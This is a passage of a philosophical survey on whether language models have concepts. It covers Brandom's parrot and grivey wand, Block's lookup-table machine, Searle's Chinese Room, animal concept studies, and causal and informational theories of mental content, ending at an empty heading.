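# Responding to Things and Having Concepts of Them in the Debate over Machine Understanding

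## Sorting things and having a concept of them

A concept is what a thinker uses to think of something as belonging to a kind or having a property, such as to think of an animal as a dog or of a tomato as ripe. Having a concept takes more than reacting to the thing. Fruit flies react differently to ripe and unripe tomatoes, and so do the optical sorting machines in canning factories, but few people would say that a sorting machine thinks of a tomato as ripe. Philosophers have long argued about what makes the difference. The argument has had a practical side since language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, began to use most words roughly as people do. Whether these systems have the corresponding concepts depends partly on how they work and partly on what having a concept requires.

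In *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, the American philosopher Robert Brandom describes a chunk of iron that rusts in some surroundings and not in others, and so, in a thin sense, sorts its surroundings into two kinds. He borrows from Hegel the example of an animal that takes something as food simply by eating it. He also imagines a parrot trained to say "That's red" when it sees something red, which makes the noise on just the occasions when a competent human observer would. Brandom says the parrot and the observer share a reliable differential responsive disposition, or responsive disposition for short, which is a reliable tendency to react differently to different inputs. *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism* adds thermostats and photocells to the list, and an engineer could wire a photocell to a loudspeaker so that it too said "That's red" at the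 right moments.

Brandom grants that the observer has awareness or understanding that the parrot and the photocell lack, but he complains that saying so doesn't explain the difference. Sensation doesn't explain it either, if the parrot sees red things much as people do. Nor does learning, since the parrot also learned its response. In Brandom's view, a creature that can learn to respond to arbitrary combinations of features has only mastered more complicated labels.

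*How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science* (Brandom, 2008) describes a case in which a person is in the parrot's position too. Suppose someone hands you a wand with a light on the handle and tells you that the light goes on whenever you point the wand at something grivey. You find that loudspeakers, cats and doorknobs are grivey, while microphones, dogs and window shades are not. With practice you could apply the label without a mistake and still have no idea what you had found out about the cat. So perfect reliability doesn't seem to be enough for having a concept, even for someone who already has thousands of others. Brandom's explanation is that nothing follows from a thing's being grivey, whereas a thing's being red implies that it is coloured and rules out its being green all over. Other philosophers agree that something is missing but disagree with Brandom about what it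 is.

One person can also have the disposition without making the judgement. Wilfrid Sellars, the philosopher on whom Brandom draws, describes John, who works in a tie shop. After the shop installs electric lights, John finds that ties he takes to be green indoors often turn out to be blue in daylight. He still feels inclined to call such a tie green, but he learns to say only that it looks green. On Brandom's reading, John has kept the old disposition but withholds the claim that used to go with it. A critic of the distinction could reply that John has merely acquired a finer disposition, one sensitive to the lighting as well as to the tie. This is a serious reply, because it implies that a concept is nothing more than enough dispositions, suitably organised.

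### What kind of thing a concept is

The word "concept" means different things in different literatures. Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, an encyclopedia entry that takes this view, compares them to words on a page because they are physical items, located in the thinker's brain, that refer to things in the world and recur whenever the thinker returns to the same subject. On this view, having the concept of a bird means having a mental representation that refers to birds and can be used in thinking.

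A rival tradition treats concepts as abilities. On this view, having the concept of a bird consists in being able to do things such as tell birds from bats or work out what follows from something's being a bird. In *Articulating Reasons*, for example, Brandom describes grasping a concept as a kind of know-how and takes as a slogan Sellars's principle that grasping a concept is mastering the use of a word.

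On a third view, which goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, concepts are abstract meanings. They are not in anyone's head, and many people can grasp the same one, much as many people can know the same theorem. (Frege called these meanings senses and used the word "concept" for something else.) This makes it easy to say what two thinkers share, but someone still has to explain what grasping an abstract meaning consists in and how it relates to what people go on to say and infer. Brandom would instead explain the content of words by their use.

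Shea gives an example that all three views can describe. Babylonian astronomers had one concept for the star they saw in the morning and another for the star they saw in the evening, without realising that both were the planet Venus. On the representational view, the astronomers stored two inner symbols for one object; on the ability view, they had two ways of picking it out; and on Frege's abstract view, they grasped two senses with a single reference. The choice between these views matters more when looking for evidence that a system has a concept. If concepts are representations, one should look inside the system for an item that refers to the right thing, and if they are abilities, one should find out what the system can do. The abstract view has no method of its own, since nobody can observe a system grasping a meaning, so in practice its defenders have to rely on one of the other two.

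### What a thinker can get wrong about a thing and still think about it

Someone who knows almost nothing about viruses might imagine them as very small insects and expect antibiotics to kill them. When he tells his employer that he has caught a virus, he is still talking and thinking about viruses, and a laboratory test could show whether he is right. A virologist thinks about the same things but knows far more about them. On the usual description, their concepts have the same content but their conceptions differ. Content is what a state is about, and it determines when the state is correct. A conception is the set of beliefs and images that a thinker associates with the concept.

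Shea has a good reason for distinguishing a concept from the information people use to sort things. Psychologists at first hoped that definitions would explain both how people sort objects and what their concepts refer to. But definitions were hard to find for all but a few concepts, and experiments provided evidence that people don't sort by them. People rely on typical features, remembered examples and small theories about causes, in a mixture that changes with the occasion. Somebody planning to hunt birds calls up different information from somebody planning to keep one as a pet. If the concept were simply the information, the hunter and the pet owner would hardly share a concept of birds, and one person's concept would change from one occasion to the next.

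So even gross ignorance does not by itself show that a thinker lacks a concept. Nor does having a lot of information show that something has one. A printed encyclopedia contains more about viruses than most of its readers will ever learn, but it isn't thinking about anything. It is less clear how little a thinker can know and still have the concept. If a man sincerely believed that viruses were a make of motorcycle, most listeners would wonder whether he was thinking about viruses at all.

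### Dividing the question

The question of whether a system has a concept can be split into parts that the system could pass or fail separately. One part is whether any of its states are about the thing in question. A state is about red things only if its correctness depends on how things are with red things, so it must be possible for the state to be wrong. Varnished iron that stays bright in the rain has made no mistake about the rain, but an observer who says "That's red" of a white wall under a red lamp is mistaken about the wall. Her state not only has an unusual cause but is also wrong, which philosophers call misrepresentation. A theory of content tries to explain what gives a state its content, and so what distinguishes her case from the iron's. Some theories appeal to what normally causes the state, and others to its proper function, which is roughly the effect for which evolution,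 learning or a designer kept it in place.

A state may be about the right thing without being conceptual. English speakers hear a sharp boundary between the sounds *r* and *l*, so something in them represents which sound has just occurred. Shea points out that a listener can hear this boundary without using any representation of the sound that could figure in deliberate thought. A small child who never mixes up "rake" and "lake" may be unable to think anything about the sound *r*. Many theorists therefore require a concept to be something a thinker can combine freely with other concepts, so that anyone who can think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji. This condition comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who called it the Generality Constraint.

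The child's hearing is about something without being conceptual. The reverse is also easy to imagine. A program might combine the symbols *F*, *G*, *a* and *b* in every way its grammar allows, and derive new strings from old ones by rule, even though nothing determines what *F* stands for.

Some philosophers think that having a concept takes more than sorting things. Brandom, following Kant, holds that applying a concept means undertaking a commitment. In *Reason, Expression, and the Philosophic Enterprise*, he writes that a person who judges that something is red becomes responsible for the judgement, so others can ask whether she is entitled to it, and she owes them reasons. He contrasts this with merely regular behaviour. Pigeons can learn to peck one button when they see a red figure and another when they see a green one. If a pigeon pecks the wrong button, the experimenter records an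 error, but it is hard to say what the pigeon had committed itself to, or which standard it would recognise itself as having missed.

This demand is stronger than room for error, since an old map can be wrong about a coastline without being answerable to anybody. One might therefore suspect that answerability is a matter of what speakers owe each other in conversation, and that an infant or a solitary animal could have concepts without it. Brandom would disagree, because he takes concepts to be the rules that settle what counts as a reason for a judgement, so they have no role in a creature that no such rule binds.

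The complaint that a machine has "only" a pattern of responses is also ambiguous, because "pattern" could refer to several different things. The most superficial is the pattern of inputs and outputs, meaning what the system would do in response to anything it might receive. A deeper pattern is the causal roles of the system's internal states, meaning what causes each state and what it causes. In the human observer, the state that prompts "That's red" also leads her to expect a match with the curtains and to doubt a friend who says the thing is green. In the parrot, the state may lead to the squawk and the hope of a nut. A third pattern is how the internal states relate to one another as a group. A system's state for red might resemble its state for orange more than its state for blue, just as red itself resembles orange more than blue.

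A system could have one of these patterns without the others. Two schoolchildren may give the same answer to every sum, although one adds and the other looks the answers up in a table. A paint manufacturer's chart arranges its samples by similarity, but no sample affects its neighbours. A philosopher who says that the right pattern is enough for having a concept must therefore say which pattern that is, and one who says that no pattern is enough must argue against each of them.

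### How a language model is built

A language model is a neural network: layers of simple numerical units, with adjustable weights on the connections between them. Nobody writes the rules of English into it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, go through the construction step by step. The software first cuts a text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed list, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. To begin with, the vector for "bank" is the same whether the sentence is about rivers or money. At each layer an attention mechanism then updates every vector with information from other tokens in the text, giving more weight to those that matter in the context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this allows the network to connect "it" with "class". The output is a probability for every token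 on the list, given all the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", for instance, the network might give the highest probability to "be". To produce a longer text, the software picks a probable token, adds it to the end and runs the network on the result.

The weights come from training. During pre-training, the network processes a large body of text and code, often trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the weights little by little so that the network gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. The resulting network continues text plausibly but follows instructions unreliably. In post-training, developers make it usable by training it further on chosen examples of requests and good replies. They then adjust it again, using human rankings of its answers, to favour replies that are helpful, honest and harmless.

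The leading systems of 2026 read and write text, take images as input, and act through software tools, for example by running programs or searching the web. They can therefore take on something close to the parrot's original task, with a photograph of a red thing in place of the thing itself.

People disagree about how much follows from this description. Millière and Buckner allow that the training data and the training goal plausibly limit what a network can come to represent. It is fair to ask whether a network that has learned only from predicting text could represent the world the text describes. But they warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference from "its pre-training rewarded prediction" to "all it does is predict". Anyone who reasons this way ignores post-training, which optimises the network for other things, and treats the goal that shaped a system as a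 full description of what the system does.

For that reason researchers also study the finished networks, and their work on grammar shows the main methods in a simple form. In behavioural tests, they give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". A model that only matched the verb to the nearest noun would favour "is". Many such tests indicate that modern models are sensitive to sentence structure. Researchers also train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict from the network's vectors whether the subject is singular or plural. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain this information, though not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use an intervention, a deliberate change to the network's internal activity. Lasri and colleagues (2022), whose experiment Millière and Buckner report,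 erased the information about number and found that the model got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, which is strong evidence that it had been relying on that information.

Grammatical number is a convenient case because it is a property of words, and words are what the network receives. For red or viruses, the same methods are not enough on their own. Researchers might find a pattern of activity that appears whenever the text concerns red things, and change the model's answers by altering it, but still not know whether the pattern was about the colour or only about the word "red".

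## Whether matching human behaviour is enough

The pattern of inputs and outputs is the easiest to check, because anyone can do so by talking to the system. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of this kind, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Suppose a machine would pass however cleverly the judge questioned it. It would answer that ripe tomatoes are red and not green all over, and it would explain why traffic lights use red. One could argue that such a machine must have the concept of red, since nobody could ask anything more of it.

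### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) described an imaginary machine to show that matching human behaviour is not enough. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations with a judge is finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list all the conversations in which one party's remarks make sense. To keep the character consistent, they might write down whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue this way for the whole hour.

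The machine's replies always make sense, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". When it makes a clever pun, it is repeating one that a programmer thought of and put on the list. Block compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in his game against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but we can't judge from them how well he plays.

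Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, so his point also applies to concepts. The machine prints "red" where it should, but nothing in it keeps track of red. The only connection between the conversation in which Bertha admires a red hat and the one in which she stops at a red light is that both contain the letters "red".

Block calls his conclusion psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. This view doesn't require a mind to work like ours, and Block says he would happily call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked on very different principles. He rules out one way of producing sensible replies, which is to search through a list. He admits that he can't say much about what the acceptable ways have in common, beyond being richer than that.

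The obvious complaint is that nobody could build the machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible exchanges 100 words long is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

and a table that covered them all would need that many entries. The observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of the 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences are gibberish, but this helps less than one might expect, because the judge is free to type gibberish and the machine has to reply to it. The programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge writes half of the hundred words, the table still needs 10,000⁵⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, entries. Block suggests switching to Basic English, a simplified language of 850 words, which brings the original figure down to about 10²⁹³. And a hundred words is less than a minute's talk. For a full hour, Block considers a hundred sentences, each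 chosen from 10¹⁵ meaningful ones, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of having thoughts as being able to converse sensibly. If that definition were right, a mindless machine that conversed sensibly would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. Block sees no contradiction in the machine, even if storing its tapes is physically impossible, so he concludes that the definition is wrong.

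This is a good argument against the definition, but a much weaker one against someone who treats conversation only as evidence of thought. No such table would fit into the universe, so anything that does converse well for an hour must be producing its replies in some other way, which might involve concepts.

Some philosophers also doubt that the table would be so obviously mindless. It seems fraudulent partly because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) therefore excludes tables made by people acting out the replies. Suppose a program modelled a human mind in detail, and a second program automatically converted it into a table with the same inputs and outputs. Anyone who credited the first program with thoughts would then have to explain how the conversion removed them. Block answers that a table produced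 by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent as one produced by programmers, because the machine does so little when it replies. But someone who cares only about inputs and outputs has no reason to accept this, and Block has to rely on the reader's sense that looking things up isn't thinking.

### Why language models are not tables

A language model contains nothing like Block's table. Its training text may run to some 10¹³ words, so that text contains at most about 10¹³ hundred-word passages, a negligible fraction of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible ones. Almost any long conversation is therefore new to the model. Millière and Buckner point out that models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to do so is limited and they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), verbatim copying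 is vanishingly rare compared with everything else the models do.

Experiments with smaller networks show how a system can stop relying on stored answers. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes one in which a network learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. At first the network memorised the examples it had seen. With more training it developed a general method for working out the answer, and then it lost the parts that had stored the individual sums.

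Li and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with the board game Othello. They trained a network on millions of lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board, and it learned to continue a game with a legal move up to 99.99 per cent of the time. Then they trained it again on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play. When they tested it on ordinary games, 99.98 per cent of its moves were legal. A lookup table made from the training games would have had no entries for the missing quarter. *Representation in large language models* (2025) takes this result as strong evidence against the lookup view, but cautions that such tests do not by themselves prove that the network represents anything.

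The caution is reasonable, because looking things up is not the only way to cheat. Block himself mentions a more practical machine that combines a modest stock of stored conversations with a bag of tricks. The tricks would resemble those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If you told ELIZA that your father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when you thought of your father. A sceptic could say that a language model is a much better machine of this mixed kind, which does well on tasks that resemble its training examples and badly on others. Millière and Buckner report some evidence for this: small changes in the wording of a task can make a model perform drastically worse, and in some tests models define a concept correctly but then misapply it. Such failures are hard to interpret, however, because people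 who have a concept also make mistakes with it when a task is confusing in other ways.

### The Chinese Room

John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, goes much further than Block and argues that no program is enough for understanding. He imagines himself locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of English rules for choosing which Chinese characters to hand out when others come in. He applies the rules by looking only at the characters' shapes. The people outside call the incoming characters stories and questions, and they call what he hands out answers. Suppose one story is about a man who storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger is burnt, and someone outside asks in Chinese whether the man ate it. Searle hands out the characters for "no" without knowing that the story has a hamburger in it. He is doing everything a computer does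 when it runs the program, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese, so he concludes that the computer doesn't either.

Block's argument doesn't apply to a language model, but this one does. Given enough time, a person could do all of a model's multiplications with pencil and paper, and so write excellent Chinese without learning the language.

The best-known response is the systems reply, which holds that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, he argues, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

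This answer depends on the premise that a person who contains a system and does all its work must understand whatever the system understands. The premise is natural but not obviously true, because systems often lack the properties of the systems they contain. For example, a computer can simulate a second computer that freezes while the first keeps working. It isn't clear why a man who doesn't understand Chinese couldn't similarly contain a system that does.

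Defenders of the systems reply need the premise that running the right program is enough for understanding, no matter who or what runs it. Searle rightly objects that the only reason they offer is that the answers are good, when the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. The systems reply shows at most that his conclusion doesn't follow, and someone who wants to show that the system understands Chinese needs a separate argument.

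Block is again more moderate than Searle. He thinks some systems in which a person shuffles symbols would be intelligent, and that the others are not because the causal relations among their states don't mirror those among ours. This doesn't address Searle's further complaint, which is about content. The part of him that speaks English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, but the part that handles Chinese has only rules about which squiggle follows which. We would need a theory of content to say whether this complaint is fair.

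### Pigeons and a parrot

Psychologists who study animals had already faced the problem of inferring concepts from behaviour. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported showing pigeons colour photographs of everyday scenes. A bird could get food by pecking only when the photograph had people in it. The people differed in number, clothing and position, and objects often hid part of them, so the birds could not rely on any single shape or colour. The pigeons learned to peck more at the photographs with people, including ones they had never seen. Herrnstein and Loveland took this as evidence that pigeons could form a complex visual concept. In 1976 Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable reported that pigeons could also tell photographs with trees from photographs without them.

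The pigeons also sorted new photographs correctly, so they had not simply memorised the right answers. But the philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Hauser argued in 1991 that even this sort of sorting is not enough for having a concept. *What Frege asked Alex the parrot* (Nelson, 2020) quotes their example of a person who is taught to pick out distributors from other engine parts by their shapes. The person might become very good at this without having any idea what a distributor is, and so without having the concept.

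Allen and Hauser proposed that an animal with a concept should be able to recognise the same thing by different signs and use the information in different situations. Ants of some species carry dead nestmates out of the nest, but they do so in response to a chemical, oleic acid, and will also drag out a live ant dabbed with it. Since they rely on a single sign and have a single response, this behaviour gives us little reason to credit them with a concept of death. The pigeons respond to a much more complicated sign, but the experiment allowed them only one response. This weakens the evidence that pigeons have a concept of a person, but it doesn't prove that they lack one.

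Irene Pepperberg's thirty years of work with Alex, an African grey parrot, provide much richer evidence. In a typical lesson, Alex watched two people handle an object that interested him. One asked the other what it was or what colour it was, and handed it over as a reward for a correct answer. If the answer was wrong, the questioner scolded the other person and hid the object for a while. Sometimes the two people swapped roles, and Alex took turns as well. By Pepperberg's account, he learned labels for more than fifty objects, seven colours, five shapes and quantities up to six, and he could use the category words "color" and "shape". His word for a triangle was "three-corner". He once asked for "rock corn" and ate the dried kernel the researchers gave him, although Pepperberg is careful not to make too much of this.

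Brandom's parrot can only squawk "That's red", with no idea of what follows from it. Nelson doesn't dispute that having a concept requires grasping such connections, but he argues that Alex did grasp them. He suspects that the tests with colour words wouldn't convince someone like Brandom, so he relies on Alex's ability to answer "How many?" As Frege pointed out, this question has no answer until we know what we are counting. If a tray held four keys and six red things, an animal that linked the tray to a single number would give the wrong answer for either the keys or the red things. Nelson concludes that Alex must have grasped a connection between the number and the kind of thing he was counting.

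This would be more than Brandom's parrot can do. A critic could still say that Alex had learned an elaborate sorting task with two inputs, the question and the tray, without grasping what follows from there being four keys. Nelson considers two other objections: that Alex made too few connections to count as having concepts, and that he was like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unintended cues from the people around it. Nelson replies that Pepperberg controlled for such cues in many ways. Even if Alex falls short, a parrot could in principle meet Brandom's standard, and whether any parrot does is a question for experiment.

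### Interpreting behaviour

Block and Searle both assume that having thoughts takes more than behaving as though one had them. Interpretationists are less sure, and hold that a system has whatever beliefs and other mental states best make sense of what it does. To predict a chess computer's next move, for example, you can usually ignore the electronics, assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and work out what it would be sensible to do. Daniel Dennett, an interpretationist, calls this taking the intentional stance. If the stance reliably predicts a great deal that you couldn't easily have predicted otherwise, he thinks the system really has those beliefs and desires. He will even say that a thermostat has a few beliefs about the temperature, though he thinks there is little to gain from saying so.

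Block's machine is an awkward case for this view. The best way to predict its replies is to assume that it has Aunt Bertha's opinions, so it seems that Dennett should say it has them. In a 1978 response to an early version of Block's paper, Dennett suggested counting sensible replies as intelligent only if the system avoids an exponential explosion, in which each extra step multiplies the resources it needs. A lookup table like Block's fails this condition. A language model seems to meet it, since the computation for each pass through a text grows roughly with the square of the text's length, far slower than exponential growth.

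Block replies that Dennett has conceded the point, because the new condition is about how the system works inside. He also says the condition is ambiguous. Some variant of his machine might pass if a system only has to delay the combinatorial explosion for long enough, but human beings might fail if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, since for all we know our brains only delay it. Block is right that Dennett has made a concession, but it is a small one, because Dennett can exclude the lookup table and still accept any mechanism of a manageable size.

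Donald Davidson's version gives more weight to a speaker's surroundings. His interpreter must work out what a stranger's words mean and what the stranger believes at the same time, by noticing which sentences the stranger accepts in which circumstances and assuming that most of the stranger's beliefs are true. A machine that only exchanges typed messages gives the interpreter very little evidence. (Davidson also thinks that a thinker must be open to correction by others.) But Block extends his example to a robot that looks up a response to everything its senses could register. The robot would say "That's red" when shown a tomato, and the interpreter could match its words to the world as easily as a person's. To deny that it had thoughts, Davidson would have to appeal to something besides its present behaviour, such as how it came to behave that way.

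### Taking a chatbot's answers at face value

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans. They start from everyday observations. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you that it is Paris. If you ask it to plan a weekend there, it makes suggestions. Their second premise is that having some mental capacities implies having others. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean, anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things has beliefs. Answering is also an action, and actions come with intentions and goals. If they are right, ChatGPT presumably has the concept of a capital.

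Cappelen and Dever think it would be odd to accept that ChatGPT answers questions but deny that it knows anything, because students show what they know by giving correct answers, and an answer that didn't come from knowledge would look like a fluke. A sceptic will probably dispute the premise that ChatGPT answers questions, and say that "understands the question" is only a manner of speaking. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are excellent at telling things with minds from things without them, and would put our reliability well above 99 per cent. They point out that we hardly ever mistake a pavement for a person, and that even ELIZA didn't fool people for long.

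Cappelen and Dever claim only that conversation is strong evidence of a mind, not that having a mind consists in it, so Block's machine doesn't trouble them. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, and it would be silly to give up this conclusion merely because an innocent man could stand there. Likewise, the mere possibility of a mindless machine that converses well doesn't show that ChatGPT is one.

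I think Cappelen and Dever are right about mere possibility, but what we learn about Jones can still change our minds. If a film showed somebody else stabbing the victim and Jones pulling out the knife, we would let him go. Likewise, if engineers opened up a chatbot and found Block's table inside, we should stop saying that it understood us, even though its answers were as good as before. Cappelen and Dever allow that there could be evidence against their conclusion, but it is hard to see how that could be true if, as they also say, the answers to their questions don't depend on any details of ChatGPT's inner workings.

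The figure of 99 per cent is also a problem because people earned that record by telling other people and animals from objects such as pavements and refrigerators, none of which had learned from trillions of words of human writing. A bank clerk who has never mistaken a blank sheet of paper for a banknote may still be fooled by a forgery. Language models may really understand, but our success with such objects gives us little reason to think so.

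### Whether it is only a choice of description

Pragmatists suspect that much of this dispute is about which description to adopt. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, observes that philosophers largely agree about what language models do. A model outputs "The capital of France is Paris", people plan their journeys accordingly, and the model adjusts its output if somebody corrects it. Philosophers disagree about what else real speech requires, such as intentions or the right causal links to the world. Leighton suggests asking which of these requirements we need for a given purpose, and he thinks we need none of them to explain how models help people coordinate and inquire. He concludes that models already take part in linguistic practice because they respond to its norms, although they do not own those norms in the sense of treating what they say as commitments for which others can hold them to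 account.

Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, takes a related approach to the word "understanding". He draws on Wittgenstein for a view of concepts that is pluralist but not relativist. On this view, people may properly use the word in different ways in different settings, but that doesn't make every use equally good.

By 1980, Searle's critics had told him that whether something understands is often a matter for decision. He agreed, but said he needed only the clear cases, such as his own understanding of English and his adding machine's complete lack of understanding. A pragmatist can reply that language models are nothing like adding machines and may well be among the unclear cases.

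Block's machine is a better test. It would help travellers just as well as a chatbot does, and it would accept corrections gracefully, so by Leighton's standard it would take part in linguistic practice too. This is harmless for somebody who only wants to get to Paris. But the machine differs from a person who has the concept of red in more than how we choose to describe them. If a technician garbled the stored conversation about Bertha's red hat, the machine would still use "red" correctly in all its other conversations, whereas a person who lost the concept of red would have trouble with hats, traffic lights and tomatoes alike. Researchers can look for the same difference in language models. The experiment on verb agreement by Lasri and colleagues is an example, since a machine that stored each sentence separately would have no shared information about number to erase.

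## Meaning from reliable causes

Searle complained that the part of him that handles Chinese has nothing to connect the character for "hamburger" with hamburgers. The simplest proposal is that causes connect the two. Smoke means fire because fires cause smoke, and perhaps thoughts about dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* credits Dennis Stampe with starting the current interest in this idea in 1977. Stampe asked what makes a photograph a picture of Judy and not of her identical twin, Trudy. It is a picture of Judy because Judy was in front of the camera. Resemblance can't be the reason, since the photograph looks just as much like Trudy.

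On a causal theory of content, being disposed to respond to something would be close to representing it. Red things reliably cause the parrot's squawk, so the squawk, or whatever in the parrot produces it, might already be about red things.

### When a signal carries information

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, makes the idea exact by using probabilities. On his definition, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when

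P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, but P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1

Here *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A petrol gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the probability of that, given the reading, is 1. The second half of the definition requires the signal to add something to *k*. If you already know that your opponent's knight is on one of two squares, a signal that it is not on the first also carries the information that it is on the second.

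Dretske also requires the signal to depend lawfully on its source. If your telephone rang whenever a stranger's did, but only by coincidence, its ringing would carry no information about the stranger's telephone.

Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1 rather than, say, 0.9. First, a signal could make it 0.91 probable that a ball is red and 0.91 probable that it is large, but only 0.82 probable that it is both. With a threshold of 0.9, the signal would carry each piece of information but not the two together. Second, information would be lost along a chain. If C makes B 0.91 probable, and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may make A only about 0.83 probable. Dretske thinks a copy of a copy should still carry the original information, which he calls the xerox principle. Third, information should be able to give us knowledge. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls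 and 6 white ones, you don't know that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, Suppes says that requiring a probability of 1 is a mistake, though not one that defeats the whole project. Dretske mentions the worry that hardly anything in the real world has a conditional probability of 1, so hardly any signal would carry information.

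If we set that worry aside, information in Dretske's sense is everywhere. Tracks in the snow, fingerprints, thermometers and rusty iron all carry it. He says it existed before minds did and was the raw material from which they developed. But it can't be false. If there is no petrol in the tank, the gauge doesn't carry the information that there is, wherever the needle points. Beliefs are often false, so having a belief must involve more than carrying information.

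### Flies and bees

Suppose a frog has an internal state that makes it shoot out its tongue. Over one summer the state occurs a hundred times, with a fly causing it 95 times and a bee 5 times. If we treat these frequencies as probabilities, then

P(fly | state) = 95/100 = 0.95

P(fly or bee | state) = 100/100 = 1

On Dretske's definition, the state carries the information that there is a fly or a bee, not that there is a fly. If the state is about whatever it carries information about, the frog was right all hundred times, including the five when it was stung. We would like to say instead that the state means "fly" and that the frog made five mistakes.

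Lowering the threshold doesn't help. At 0.9, "fly" qualifies, but so does "fly or bee", and we have no reason to choose between them. We can't choose the content with the highest probability either, because "A or B" is always at least as probable as "A". If a biologist flicked a pellet at the frog and it snapped at that too, the content would become "fly, bee or pellet". Philosophers call a statement with "or" in it a disjunction, and Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem in 1984. It affects any theory on which a state is about all of its causes, whether or not the theory uses probabilities.

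According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's mental representation of a dog might respond not only to dogs but also to a fox seen at an odd angle, a dose of LSD or the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" Even when a dog is the cause, it acts through a pattern of light on the retina, so we need a reason to say that the representation is about the dog and not the pattern.

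Stampe suggested counting only what happens in normal conditions. This excludes the LSD and foxes in fog. But it doesn't exclude being asked about Fido, which is normal, or the pattern on the retina, which is there every time somebody sees a dog.

Dretske's own remedy appeals to learning. He identifies concepts with types of internal structure that acquire the function of carrying certain information during learning, and he explains false belief as a later failure to perform that function. A child might learn to recognise dogs in a garden and only afterwards mistake a distant fox for one. An opponent can reply that a distant fox would have triggered the same state during the lessons, had one appeared, so the state only ever carried the information "dog or distant fox". Dretske could answer that the state's function was to respond to dogs, but then he needs an account of its proper function,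 and causes alone don't supply one.

The same difficulty arises for neural networks. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, note that engineers use the word "representation" for almost any useful encoding. They consider a horse that, in poor light, triggers the internal state that dogs usually trigger, and they argue that correlations can't determine whether this is an error. An engineer who saw a network do this would call it an error, because the photograph was labeled "horse". But the label records what the engineer wanted, and by that standard a gate would also be making an error when it rusts, if we wanted it to stay shiny.

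### Taking a cow for a horse

Fodor's solution is to look at how the causes depend on one another. Suppose you see a cow on a dark night and think "horse". If horses didn't make you think "horse", cows on dark nights wouldn't either, because the cow only had this effect by looking like a horse. But if cows stopped having this effect, perhaps because you started carrying a torch, horses would still make you think "horse". So the cow connection depends on the horse connection, but not the other way round. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence. He holds that a thought is about the cause that its other causes depend on in this way, so your thought was about horses and it was wrong.

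Fodor's test is less clearly helpful in the frog's case. We can imagine a frog with sharper eyes that snaps at flies but not bees, and just as easily one that snaps at bees but not flies. If neither connection depends on the other, the frog's state is not about flies in particular. Perhaps it is about small, dark, moving things, and the frog that swallows a bee has made no mistake. Some philosophers would be content with this, since we have no strong view about what frogs think.

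However, a critic could equally imagine breaking only the horse connection, so that someone thinks "horse" when she sees a cow in the dark but never when she sees a horse. Fodor has to reply either that this is too far-fetched or that she would no longer be having the same thought. The second reply assumes that we already know what the thought is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a recurring danger for causal theories, and reports that there is no general agreement on how to separate the causes that fix content from the rest.

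### Dogs that arrive as words

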